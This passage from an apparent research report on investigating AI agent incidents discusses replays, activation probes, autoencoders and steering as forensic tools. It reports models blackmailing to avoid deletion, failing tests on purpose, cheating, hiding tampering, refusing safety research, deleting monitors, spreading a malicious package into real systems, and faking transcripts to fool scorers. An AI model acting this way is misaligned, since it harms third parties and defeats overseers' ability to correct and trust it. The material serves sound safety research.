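Finding no concealment would be more informative with a positive control. Investigators could secretly instruct a copy of the model to take the shortcut and hide it, then offer it the same choice of review. If that copy chose the narrow review, they would know the test can detect concealment. The researchers concluded that Kimi does tend to avoid effort and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong.

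### Alarming behaviour with harmless explanations

In other investigations, changing the test had larger effects, and the investigators drew reassuring conclusions. The table gives the rate of an alarming behaviour before and after each change.

| Model and behaviour | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmails someone to avoid deletion | Remove one instruction | 86% | 18% |
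| DeepSeek R1 fails a maths test on purpose | Clarify what the user wants | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 fails the same test on purpose | Clarify what the user wants | 31.6% | 0% |

The blackmail test included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues found much of the blackmail depended on this instruction. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. These findings weaken the idea that the model was trying to save itself, but the rate was 18% without the instruction, which is still alarming and which the instruction doesn't explain.

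In the maths test, a document stated that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have the skill removed by further training. R1's reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a high or a low score. Aditya and Gerson rewrote the documents in two ways to make clear that the user was not asking for a low score, and the deliberate failures almost disappeared.

In a third case, researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would improve another model's general ability in maths, and gave it sample problems for checking progress. It often copied the answers to those problems into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attributed the behaviour to poor judgement, although a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to comment on this.

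*Investigating models for misalignment* presents the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Some of the models were more likely to refuse certain safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by the later Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have interpreted the requests as attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

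### Whether the record reflects the models or the tests

Misbehavior in artificial tests may have a harmless explanation more often than misbehavior in real incidents. A researcher who wants to study blackmail needs a model that blackmails often, and can easily get one by adding a strongly worded instruction. If another researcher removes the instruction and the blackmail becomes rarer, they can report the instruction as a harmless cause. Vague instructions have a similar effect because they make confusion a likely explanation for whatever the model does.

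Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same weakness across research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. They warn that studies of deception often fail to rule out role-play, and that studies of models resisting shutdown often fail to rule out ambiguous instructions. They also show that results can depend on the scoring method. When they scored the same responses with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

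Developers also search for failures deliberately. Anthropic writes simulated deployments in which a failure would plausibly cause harm and runs models through them with Petri, its open-source testing tool. These failures can help developers build safeguards, but their frequency in the simulations doesn't indicate how common they are in ordinary use.

Some explanations do concern the model itself. In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic traced overly aggressive actions to an excessive drive to complete the user's goals. The model was not working against its users, but a drive like that could cause harm in many settings, and editing one prompt wouldn't remove it.

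Aditya and Gerson also studied a case that is hard to call harmless. DeepSeek R1 took a simple maths test and found a note from an earlier instance of itself. The earlier instance wrote that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note said that a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering. The researchers conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. When the note gave "for fun" as the reason, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, which shows that it had not misunderstood the form.

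The methods have not yet been tested on a known case of scheming, so they may be better at explaining away bad behaviour than at detecting a hostile motive. The Alignment Forum post proposes building pairs of models that do the same harmful thing for different reasons. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment task. They secretly told one model to send money to "thompsom" instead of the user's friend "thompson", and for the other they edited the text so that the friend's name appeared as "thompsom" everywhere. Both models send the money to the wrong account, but a good method should incriminate only the one with the secret instruction.

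### Asking the agent why it acted

Investigators can also restore the agent's context, add a question and read the answer. They can repeat this hundreds of times with different wording. No copy remembers the earlier questions, so the agent can't use them to work out what the investigators know, as a human suspect could over several interviews.

The agent's answers can help when other evidence supports them. In one of Aditya and Gerson's environments, Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a funding email and discovered that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning for the investors in 65% of runs. The rate was 88% when the email went to the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords, which suggests that Kimi mainly warned people who stood to lose money. When asked about 70 runs in which it had warned investors, Kimi chose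 protecting the recipient over holding the company to account every time. This fits the experimental results, but the question offered only those two reasons and "other", and because Kimi always gave the same answer, we can learn little from it about any single run.

In the same environment, the model also gave misleading reasons for its edits. When it had to justify them, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs with a warning, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, while removing the risk to investors lowered it by only 11 percentage points. When the researchers made the model rank its motives instead, it usually put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments.

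A model's answers can also depend on whether it is asked as the agent or as an outsider. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the secret number task, it called reading the file legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same behaviour as an outsider. Aditya and Gerson see some rationalisation in this. It is also possible that the model has no settled opinion and that each context produces a different one. An investigator who asked only the agent itself would probably have recorded the cheating as an honest mistake.

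A denial is especially weak evidence. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and don't confess to them when asked directly. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models were more candid when nobody had trained them to hide anything. Researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general. The models described themselves as more harmful after this training, and as less harmful after further training had corrected them. Such answers describe a general tendency and don't explain why a model deleted a particular file.

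An agent may not have special knowledge of its own reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. Earlier results on simpler tasks are mixed. If the finding holds for larger models, the agent's explanation deserves about as much weight as one from another model that has read the same transcript and had the same training.

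### The dispute over DeepSeek R1 and o3

Researchers disagree about why some models failed the maths test on purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment*, an earlier paper, found that it took many explicit instructions to stop o3's deliberate failures completely. One clear sentence might have been enough if o3 had simply misunderstood the user, so this finding seems to favour the explanation that o3 was trying to get deployed. But a gradual decline in failures fits both explanations, because each added instruction would also clear up some confusion. The rewritten documents are stronger evidence for a misunderstanding, since they eliminated o3's deliberate failures even though they didn't include an instruction not to underperform.

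However, the rewriting may have done more than clarify the document. One version removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed" and made the document longer, which may have drawn the model's attention away from deployment. The other moved the passage about the consequences into a list of changes marked as removed. The consequences were still meant to apply, but a model could have concluded that they didn't and that it had nothing to gain from failing.

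R1's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one trace, it wrote "The goal is to be deployed" and decided to get at least five of the ten questions wrong. It may have meant the user's goal or its own. Aditya and Gerson are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought.

A further replay could distinguish between the explanations by changing the document to say that a high score will cause a different model to be withdrawn. A model that reads the document as a hidden request for a low score should still fail, while one that is protecting its own deployment has no reason to.

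### What a replay can miss

Investigators cannot restore a company's live database or a stranger's server to its earlier state, so they have to simulate these systems in the replay. The model's next command is unaffected, because it depends only on text the model has already received. Later commands also depend on what the simulated systems return, so investigators can repeat the replay with several different simulations. If the agent hides the deletion in all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on how the systems were simulated.

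Rare acts are harder to study. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs, investigators need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. They can often get by with far fewer if they start late in the transcript, after the unlikely events that led to the act. For example, a single paragraph raised Kimi K2.5's rate of cheating from 6% to 86%.

If the behaviour came from recent training, they can also exaggerate the effect of that training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the scores that the model gives each possible next token before and after the training. It then samples from

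score after + α × (score after − score before),

where a larger α exaggerates the change more. Behaviour that normally appears only once in a million samples can then show up in far fewer runs. The exaggerated model is no longer the suspect, so the method can reveal what to look for but not how often the suspect would do it.

Edits are difficult to get right because one cause can hide the effect of another. Moving the company in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%, a change an investigator might dismiss. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same edit reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. Testing every combination of ten possible causes would take 1,024 versions of the environment, so investigators have to choose the most plausible causes from the transcript.

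An edit can also fail to remove what it targets. When the researchers changed the surveillance target from people to vehicles, the model stopped citing human rights but still gave ethical reasons in 26% of runs. Reading the new transcripts reveals such failures. It also helps to test two differently worded edits with the same purpose, since they are less likely to share a flaw.

### When the model suspects a test

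Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Aditya and Gerson distinguish it from simulation awareness, in which the model notices that its surroundings seem artificial but doesn't work out what the test measures. A model that works out what the test measures can adjust its behaviour to look good. In Aditya and Gerson's funding email experiments, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it warned investors about as often in those runs as in the others.

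These figures include only suspicions that the model wrote down. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic has looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 using tools that read the models' activations, but there is no independent way to check the tools' output in such cases.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave worse. Lindner and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models sometimes recognise that a test is looking for a particular misaligned act and then perform it on purpose. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats a test as a puzzle that calls for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. A replay could therefore make a suspect agent look either better or worse than it is.

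An exact replay largely avoids the problem at first. If the model receives the same tokens as the original agent, it cannot tell the replay from the real event, and it computes its next command in the same way. Only the edits and invented responses can reveal the replay. Investigators can measure how much this matters by adding a sentence saying that the situation is a test, or that it is real, and comparing the rates.

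The original agent may also have suspected it was being tested when it acted. If it reasoned about the monitor as part of a puzzle before deleting it, investigators should check whether it would also delete a monitor it believed to be real.

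## Reading the model's internal activations

An agent can suspect that it is being tested, or recognise a file as its monitor, without writing this in the transcript. A replay then reveals the thought only through what the agent does. The activations may also contain it, because the model computes every word it writes from them. Investigators can read the activations while the agent stays contained, since this requires only forward passes over existing text.

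### Collecting activations from a transcript

Investigators load the weights on an isolated machine and feed in the exact tokens the agent had in its context. A few lines of extra code copy the activations at layers the investigators choose, usually from the residual stream. This is a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The software then discards the model's next-token predictions or saves them to compare with the logs.

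In nearly all current language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Investigators can therefore run the whole transcript through the model in one pass without later events affecting the activations at the moment of the deletion. If compaction shortened the context while the agent was working, investigators need a separate pass for each version of the context.

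These numbers rarely mean anything individually, so investigators need a tool to interpret them and have to decide where to look. For the deleted monitor, the obvious places are the name of the monitoring file, the last token before the delete command and the agent's later report on its work. A reading is high or low only relative to another, so investigators also need a comparison, such as the same transcript with the file described as an old test script.

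### Linear probes

A linear probe turns the activations at one token into a probability that some property is present:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In a toy case with three activations, *h* = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), *w* = (2, 1, 1.5) and *b* = −2. Then *w* · *h* + *b* = 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.9, and the probe gives a probability of 71%.

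Researchers find *w* and *b* by training on labelled examples. For the deleted monitor, they might collect activations from a thousand passages, half about agents handling a monitor and half about agents handling some other file. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 8,192 activations per token, so a probe can almost always separate a thousand examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that it detects the right thing, and researchers have to test it on new examples with different wording and tasks. These tests can reveal, for example, that a probe detects only the word "monitor" and not whether the agent is handling one.

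A probe also detects only the distinction its examples define. Anthropic ran probes for dangerous hacking over transcripts of three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The probes flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. This confirms that the agents were hacking, which nobody disputed, but it does not show whether they knew the targets were real.

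Even a successful probe shows only that the information was available in the activations. The model may not have used it.

### Sparse autoencoders and lenses

To train a probe, investigators have to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds recurring patterns, called features, without labels. In a common version, it converts the activations *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

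*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) and *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes using many features at once, so only a few are active at any token. A person or another model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example "deleting files" or "hiding information".

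Labelling features is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the output of such tools still takes work to interpret. The features also have unpredictable gaps in coverage, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). If no feature for oversight is active before the delete command, the autoencoder may not have one.

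Lenses are simpler tools that return single words. The logit lens applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to see which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Anthropic's template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large collection of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of the Jacobian lens that more reliably picks up the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

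### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?" To train one, researchers need examples with known answers. For instance, they can ask what the developer's instructions were, because the researchers wrote those instructions themselves. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers about motives, so an investigator who asks about a motive relies on the oracle to generalise from easier questions.

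Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Each consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

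FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation. If a motive accounted for 1% of the variation, a description could omit it and still score well.

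Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so some contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually have the right theme even when the details are wrong, and that claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. An investigator can take repeated references to oversight seriously, but shouldn't quote a sentence from a description as if the model had thought it.

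The verbaliser is an altered copy of the model under investigation. It writes text even though the original model does not, so investigators should keep it away from tools too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly check whether the descriptions reveal that a model suspects a test, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the rates as 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and under 1% of real conversations. A tool that only recognised the style of test problems could produce the same difference, and making the tests more realistic also removes some of that style.

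### Steering

A model that reads a file name containing "monitor" will probably represent the idea of monitoring, even if that idea doesn't affect what it does. Researchers test whether a representation causes a behaviour or only accompanies it by changing the representation during the forward pass, which is called steering, and checking whether the output changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They called the difference between the two results Δ and added it to the model's activations at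 that one token:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the endings made little sense. The plan may have mattered more at another layer, or the model may have spread it over several tokens. Failed steering therefore doesn't show that a representation played no part.

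In the case of the deleted monitor, investigators could subtract the representation of the file as oversight from the model's activations just before the delete command. If the agent deleted the file because it was oversight, this should make the deletion less likely. If the agent thought the file was useless code, subtracting the representation should change little, but strengthening it should make the agent more likely to leave the file alone.

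For this test, investigators can run the recorded transcript through the model with and without the change and compare the probabilities of the recorded command, so the model doesn't have to write anything. They should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model.

### Tests on models with known secrets

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could uncover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, including exploiting those systems' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model,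 did not.

The result doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model, and agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without access to the training data.

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison across 56 models that have hidden behaviours and don't confess to them when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. One teaching method used conversations in which the model showed the behaviour, and the other used 40,000 invented documents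 that described it.

An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one other tool. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
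| Letting the model write the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read activations. Their advantage came from the helper model. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. All three need the model under investigation to generate text, so an investigator limited to forward passes could not use them.

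Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations, and they often made success less likely when models had the stronger training against confessing.

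Activation oracles were among the most useful tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, in one group of models, the investigating agent identified the models' opposition to AI regulation in 88% of runs with an oracle and in none without one. Sparse autoencoders helped less overall, but in one investigation they returned features labelled "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", which led the agent to the right answer.

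The investigating agents often failed to make use of good evidence from their tools. They used some effective tools only five or ten times before going back to chatting. They followed false leads, especially from models steered towards honesty, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising its importance. More persistent human investigators, or a better agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, might have learned more from the same readings.

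The task in *AuditBench* also differs from investigating an incident. Its agent didn't know what it was looking for and read activations from 50 general prompts. Someone investigating the deleted monitor knows which act to explain and can read the activations from just before it. However, the motive for that act may be harder to find than most of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. Those are visible once someone finds the right prompt, but two agents with different motives may write exactly the same delete command.

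### Why altered models may be easier to read

Researchers who want to know in advance what a model is hiding usually have to train the secret into it, and this may leave traces that natural misalignment would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which simple interpretability techniques revealed the subject of the documents used to alter a model. Training on thousands of documents about one subject seems to make the model represent that subject even when it is processing unrelated text.

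The autoencoder result on AI regulation fits this explanation. The features appeared on general prompts that an investigator would use with any model, which suggests that training had made the subject unusually prominent. If an ordinary coding agent came to resent its monitor during months of training on varied tasks, investigators would have no reason to expect "resentment of monitors" among its strongest features when it answers a question about cooking.

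*AuditBench* provides some evidence that the training method affects how easy a model is to investigate. Before the researchers trained the models to hide their behaviour, those trained on documents confessed to it on about 51% of prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. The document-trained models remained easier to investigate afterwards. Both kinds acquired their behaviour in one short round of training on a narrow set of examples, so even the conversation-trained models may be easier to read than a model whose behaviour arose naturally.

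Researchers trained the *AuditBench* models specifically to hide their behaviour, but an agent that cut a corner on its own may never have learned to hide anything. Its activations could be easier to interpret than those of the best-defended *AuditBench* models. To test this, researchers would need incidents whose cause is already known from another source, such as training records.

### What activations added in real investigations

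A harmless case of this kind came up before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or another language, and researchers could not tell why from the transcripts. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led Anthropic to search the training data, where it confirmed the lead by finding English translations of questions paired with answers in the original language.

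In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the same tool revealed that the model had reasoned about how a grader would assess its work without writing that reasoning in the training transcripts. Anthropic also reported that the model had behaved recklessly, including by searching for users' passwords and keys through low-level access to running programs. Unwritten reasoning about grading could explain why a model takes a shortcut, but to show that it does, investigators would have to change that reasoning by steering the model or editing the task.

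Activations could also help investigators determine whether Claude Opus 4.5 thought planted search results were an attack before inventing results of its own. They can look for signs of suspicion in the activations as the model reads the planted text, before it has written a reply that might rationalise its choice.

Anthropic's most detailed public use of activations was to study an attack by Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model used a password leaked by one of those machines to get into a real company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its chain of thought that all this was a simulation.

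On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company withdrew this conclusion and conceded that it should not have relied only on what the model wrote. The table shows the evidence Anthropic had gathered by then.

| Evidence | Finding about Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | It clearly treated incoming results as signs of the real internet for 1% of actions |
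| Fresh copies that saw each result separately | They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems |
| Replays with stronger signs of a real network | At one point it acknowledged a possibly real target in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but attacked about as often |
| Replays with a flat statement that the host was real | It never uploaded the package by its original route |
| T-lens | Words of doubt registered at 11.6% of positions where it called the network simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text |
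| Natural language autoencoder, on the transcript | 44 of 234 actions that mentioned a simulation carried a signal that the network was real |
| Natural language autoencoder, on later answers | 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers carried a consistent signal of rationalisation |

The first four rows already show that the model interpreted evidence in a way that suited its task. The activations hint that it also represented doubts it did not write down. This hint bears on the most important question in the case, because if those doubts amounted to knowing that the network was real, the attack would look more like misalignment and less like a mistake.

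This evidence is still only a hint. The model had just received results from real websites, so a description such as "the network is real" may reflect what those results looked like rather than a conclusion the model had drawn. We can't judge the 44 signals without knowing how often the tool gives the same signal when an agent really is in a simulation. Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation for the third reading. The description may only summarise the text, since an answer arguing that the network is simulated does build a case for continuing.

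An internal research model that attacked a neighbouring system in another test produced a similar result. In 225 of 300 answers it said that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a consistent signal of rationalisation, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes random error less likely, but it cannot exclude the innocent explanation, because the answers where the model stopped contain no argument for continuing.

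In the transcript itself, the research model's activations pointed to rationalisation in only one place, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere they gave no sign that it was withholding doubts. This supports the view that the model was more sincere than Mythos 5, but only modestly, because the tool can miss things.

Anthropic calls the activation readings inconclusive on their own. It puts the most trust in the chain of thought and in the models' answers to questions, mainly because researchers have the most experience with them. But in this incident the chain of thought misled both people and one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

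Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the July attack on Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in the report by Wijk and colleagues or in OpenAI's report. The outside investigators could not run the sealed model, whereas Anthropic still had usable weights for the models in its own incidents.

### How much an alarm should change an investigator's mind

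Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 90% of agents that knowingly went against their developer and for 1% of all others. The probability that an alarm is correct then depends on how common such agents are among those the developer checks. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Checking all agents | Checking only suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Misaligned agents among them | 100 (1 in 1,000) | 100 (10%) |
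| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 90 / 1,089 = 8% | 90 / 99 = 91% |

A tool that is nearly useless as proof in routine monitoring could be strong evidence against an agent that has already deleted its monitor. But the 1% false alarm rate may not hold for suspects. An innocent agent that deleted a monitor by mistake has also processed text about monitors, deletion and permissions, and the tool could react to those subjects. If the rate among innocent suspects were 20%, the second column would contain 180 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is correct would fall to 33%. Researchers should therefore measure false alarms on agents that deleted monitors for harmless reasons.

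Checking more tokens also produces more false alarms. If a probe gives a false alarm at 1% of tokens, a transcript of 100,000 tokens will produce about 1,000. Investigators can reduce the problem by choosing in advance which tokens to examine, or by requiring a pattern across several readings. Anthropic, for example, counted a signal of rationalisation as stable only if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five repeated descriptions.

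A clean reading is harder to interpret than an alarm. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but holds that failing to do so "tells us little". Suppose a suspect has a 10% chance of being misaligned. A clean reading lowers that to about 1% if the tool catches 90% of misaligned agents, but only to about 6% if it catches 40%. No one has measured this rate on agents that became misaligned naturally, so a developer who wants to clear a suspect should rely more on other evidence.

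### Why a second reading adds less than it seems to

If two tools raise an alarm about the same agent, multiplying the strength of the evidence is valid only if the tools make mistakes independently. In the first column of the table, a second tool with the same error rates and entirely independent mistakes would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so a double alarm would have an 89% chance of being correct.

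Two tools that read the same activations will not make independent errors. If the suspect has just read a long security manual, its activations will contain a lot about evading detection, and both a probe and an autoencoder may flag that. Suppose the second tool confirms 95% of the first tool's correct alarms but also repeats half of its false ones. The two tools would then agree on about 86 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so an alarm from both would have only a 15% chance of being correct, up from 8% for the first tool alone.

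Agreement between tools helps exclude some errors. Anthropic reasonably treats it as meaningful evidence when the T-lens and a natural language autoencoder indicate similar concepts, because the two are unlikely to invent the same detail. This agreement supports the claim that the activations contain a concept, but it is much weaker evidence that the concept was the agent's motive, because both tools would find it equally well if the agent had merely read about it. Having a verbaliser describe the same activation five times helps even less, since it only averages out the randomness in one tool's wording.

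Evidence is more valuable when its sources could fail for different reasons. A replay with edited instructions tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on a supposed motive, and training records may show where the motive came from. Neither is fully independent of the activations, but a misleading security manual is unlikely to distort all three in the same way. For the Russian answers, the malformed training data answered a question that further descriptions could not.

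### Where these methods stood in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully explain how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including forensic investigations of incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change in Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

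One reason for Anthropic's change is that models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is the growing number of real incidents. Besides the attack through PyPI, Lindsey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs.

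Anthropic's working monitors include tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their efficacy and limits. Anthropic said in September that it prefers to monitor the chain of thought rather than activations, but this preference will become harder to maintain if models keep writing down less of what they compute.

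## When the suspect tampers with the evidence

Evidence can be wrong by accident, as when a transcript has gaps or an activation-reading tool raises a false alarm, but a suspect agent may also falsify it. Suppose the transcript shows the agent running a harmless test at the moment a monitoring file disappeared. Another program may have deleted the file, or the agent may have deleted it and faked the record. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI developed ways to fake such records, although investigators found only small experiments with these methods.

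### What counts as anti-forensics

Harris (2006) defined anti-forensics as any attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to an investigation. Harris's categories are destroying evidence, hiding it, counterfeiting it and eliminating its sources so that no record is ever made. Rogers, in *Anti-Forensics*, has a separate category for attacks on the investigator's process and tools. Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, described Rogers's scheme as widely adopted and extended it after collecting 308 anti-forensic tools. Most of these acts have a counterpart for an AI agent.

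| Type of act | On an ordinary computer | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Storing data in a rarely used part of the disk | Keeping notes or messages in a service nobody thinks to search |
| Destroying | Wiping log files | Deleting logs or saved notes |
| Faking | Changing the time at which a file was last edited | Making the record show a different command or result from the real one |
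| Attacking the tools | Exploiting a flaw in forensic software | Writing text that misleads an AI model reading the transcript |

An agent that deletes its monitor to avoid scrutiny eliminates a source of evidence, in Harris's terms. But if it deleted the monitor because it thought the code was useless, many specialists would not call that anti-forensics. In *SoK*, a review of 123 papers, Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) argue that intent distinguishes anti-forensics from other obstacles to an investigation. A cloud company that deletes old data to save money creates an obstacle for investigators, whereas a hacker who deletes logs to thwart them is practising anti-forensics. Conlan and colleagues use a broader definition that includes tools nobody designed to obstruct an investigation.

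The narrower definition is hard to apply to suspect agents, because investigators usually don't know the agent's intent yet. If they call a missing log anti-forensics at the start, they have assumed the answer to their main question. Records can also disappear because of compaction or a crash, so a gap alone is weak evidence of guilt.

Schneider and colleagues reviewed 123 papers, and falsification was the most common subject, with 42. They found no papers on anti-forensics in investigations of AI systems, though their search ended in July 2024. That gap makes the July 2026 transcripts unusually valuable, because they record in detail how agents worked on the problem.

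### How agents falsified their transcripts

Many of the July agents had cheated to get their answers and wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with these transcripts. They think the true share is higher because the AI classifier they used had a narrow definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

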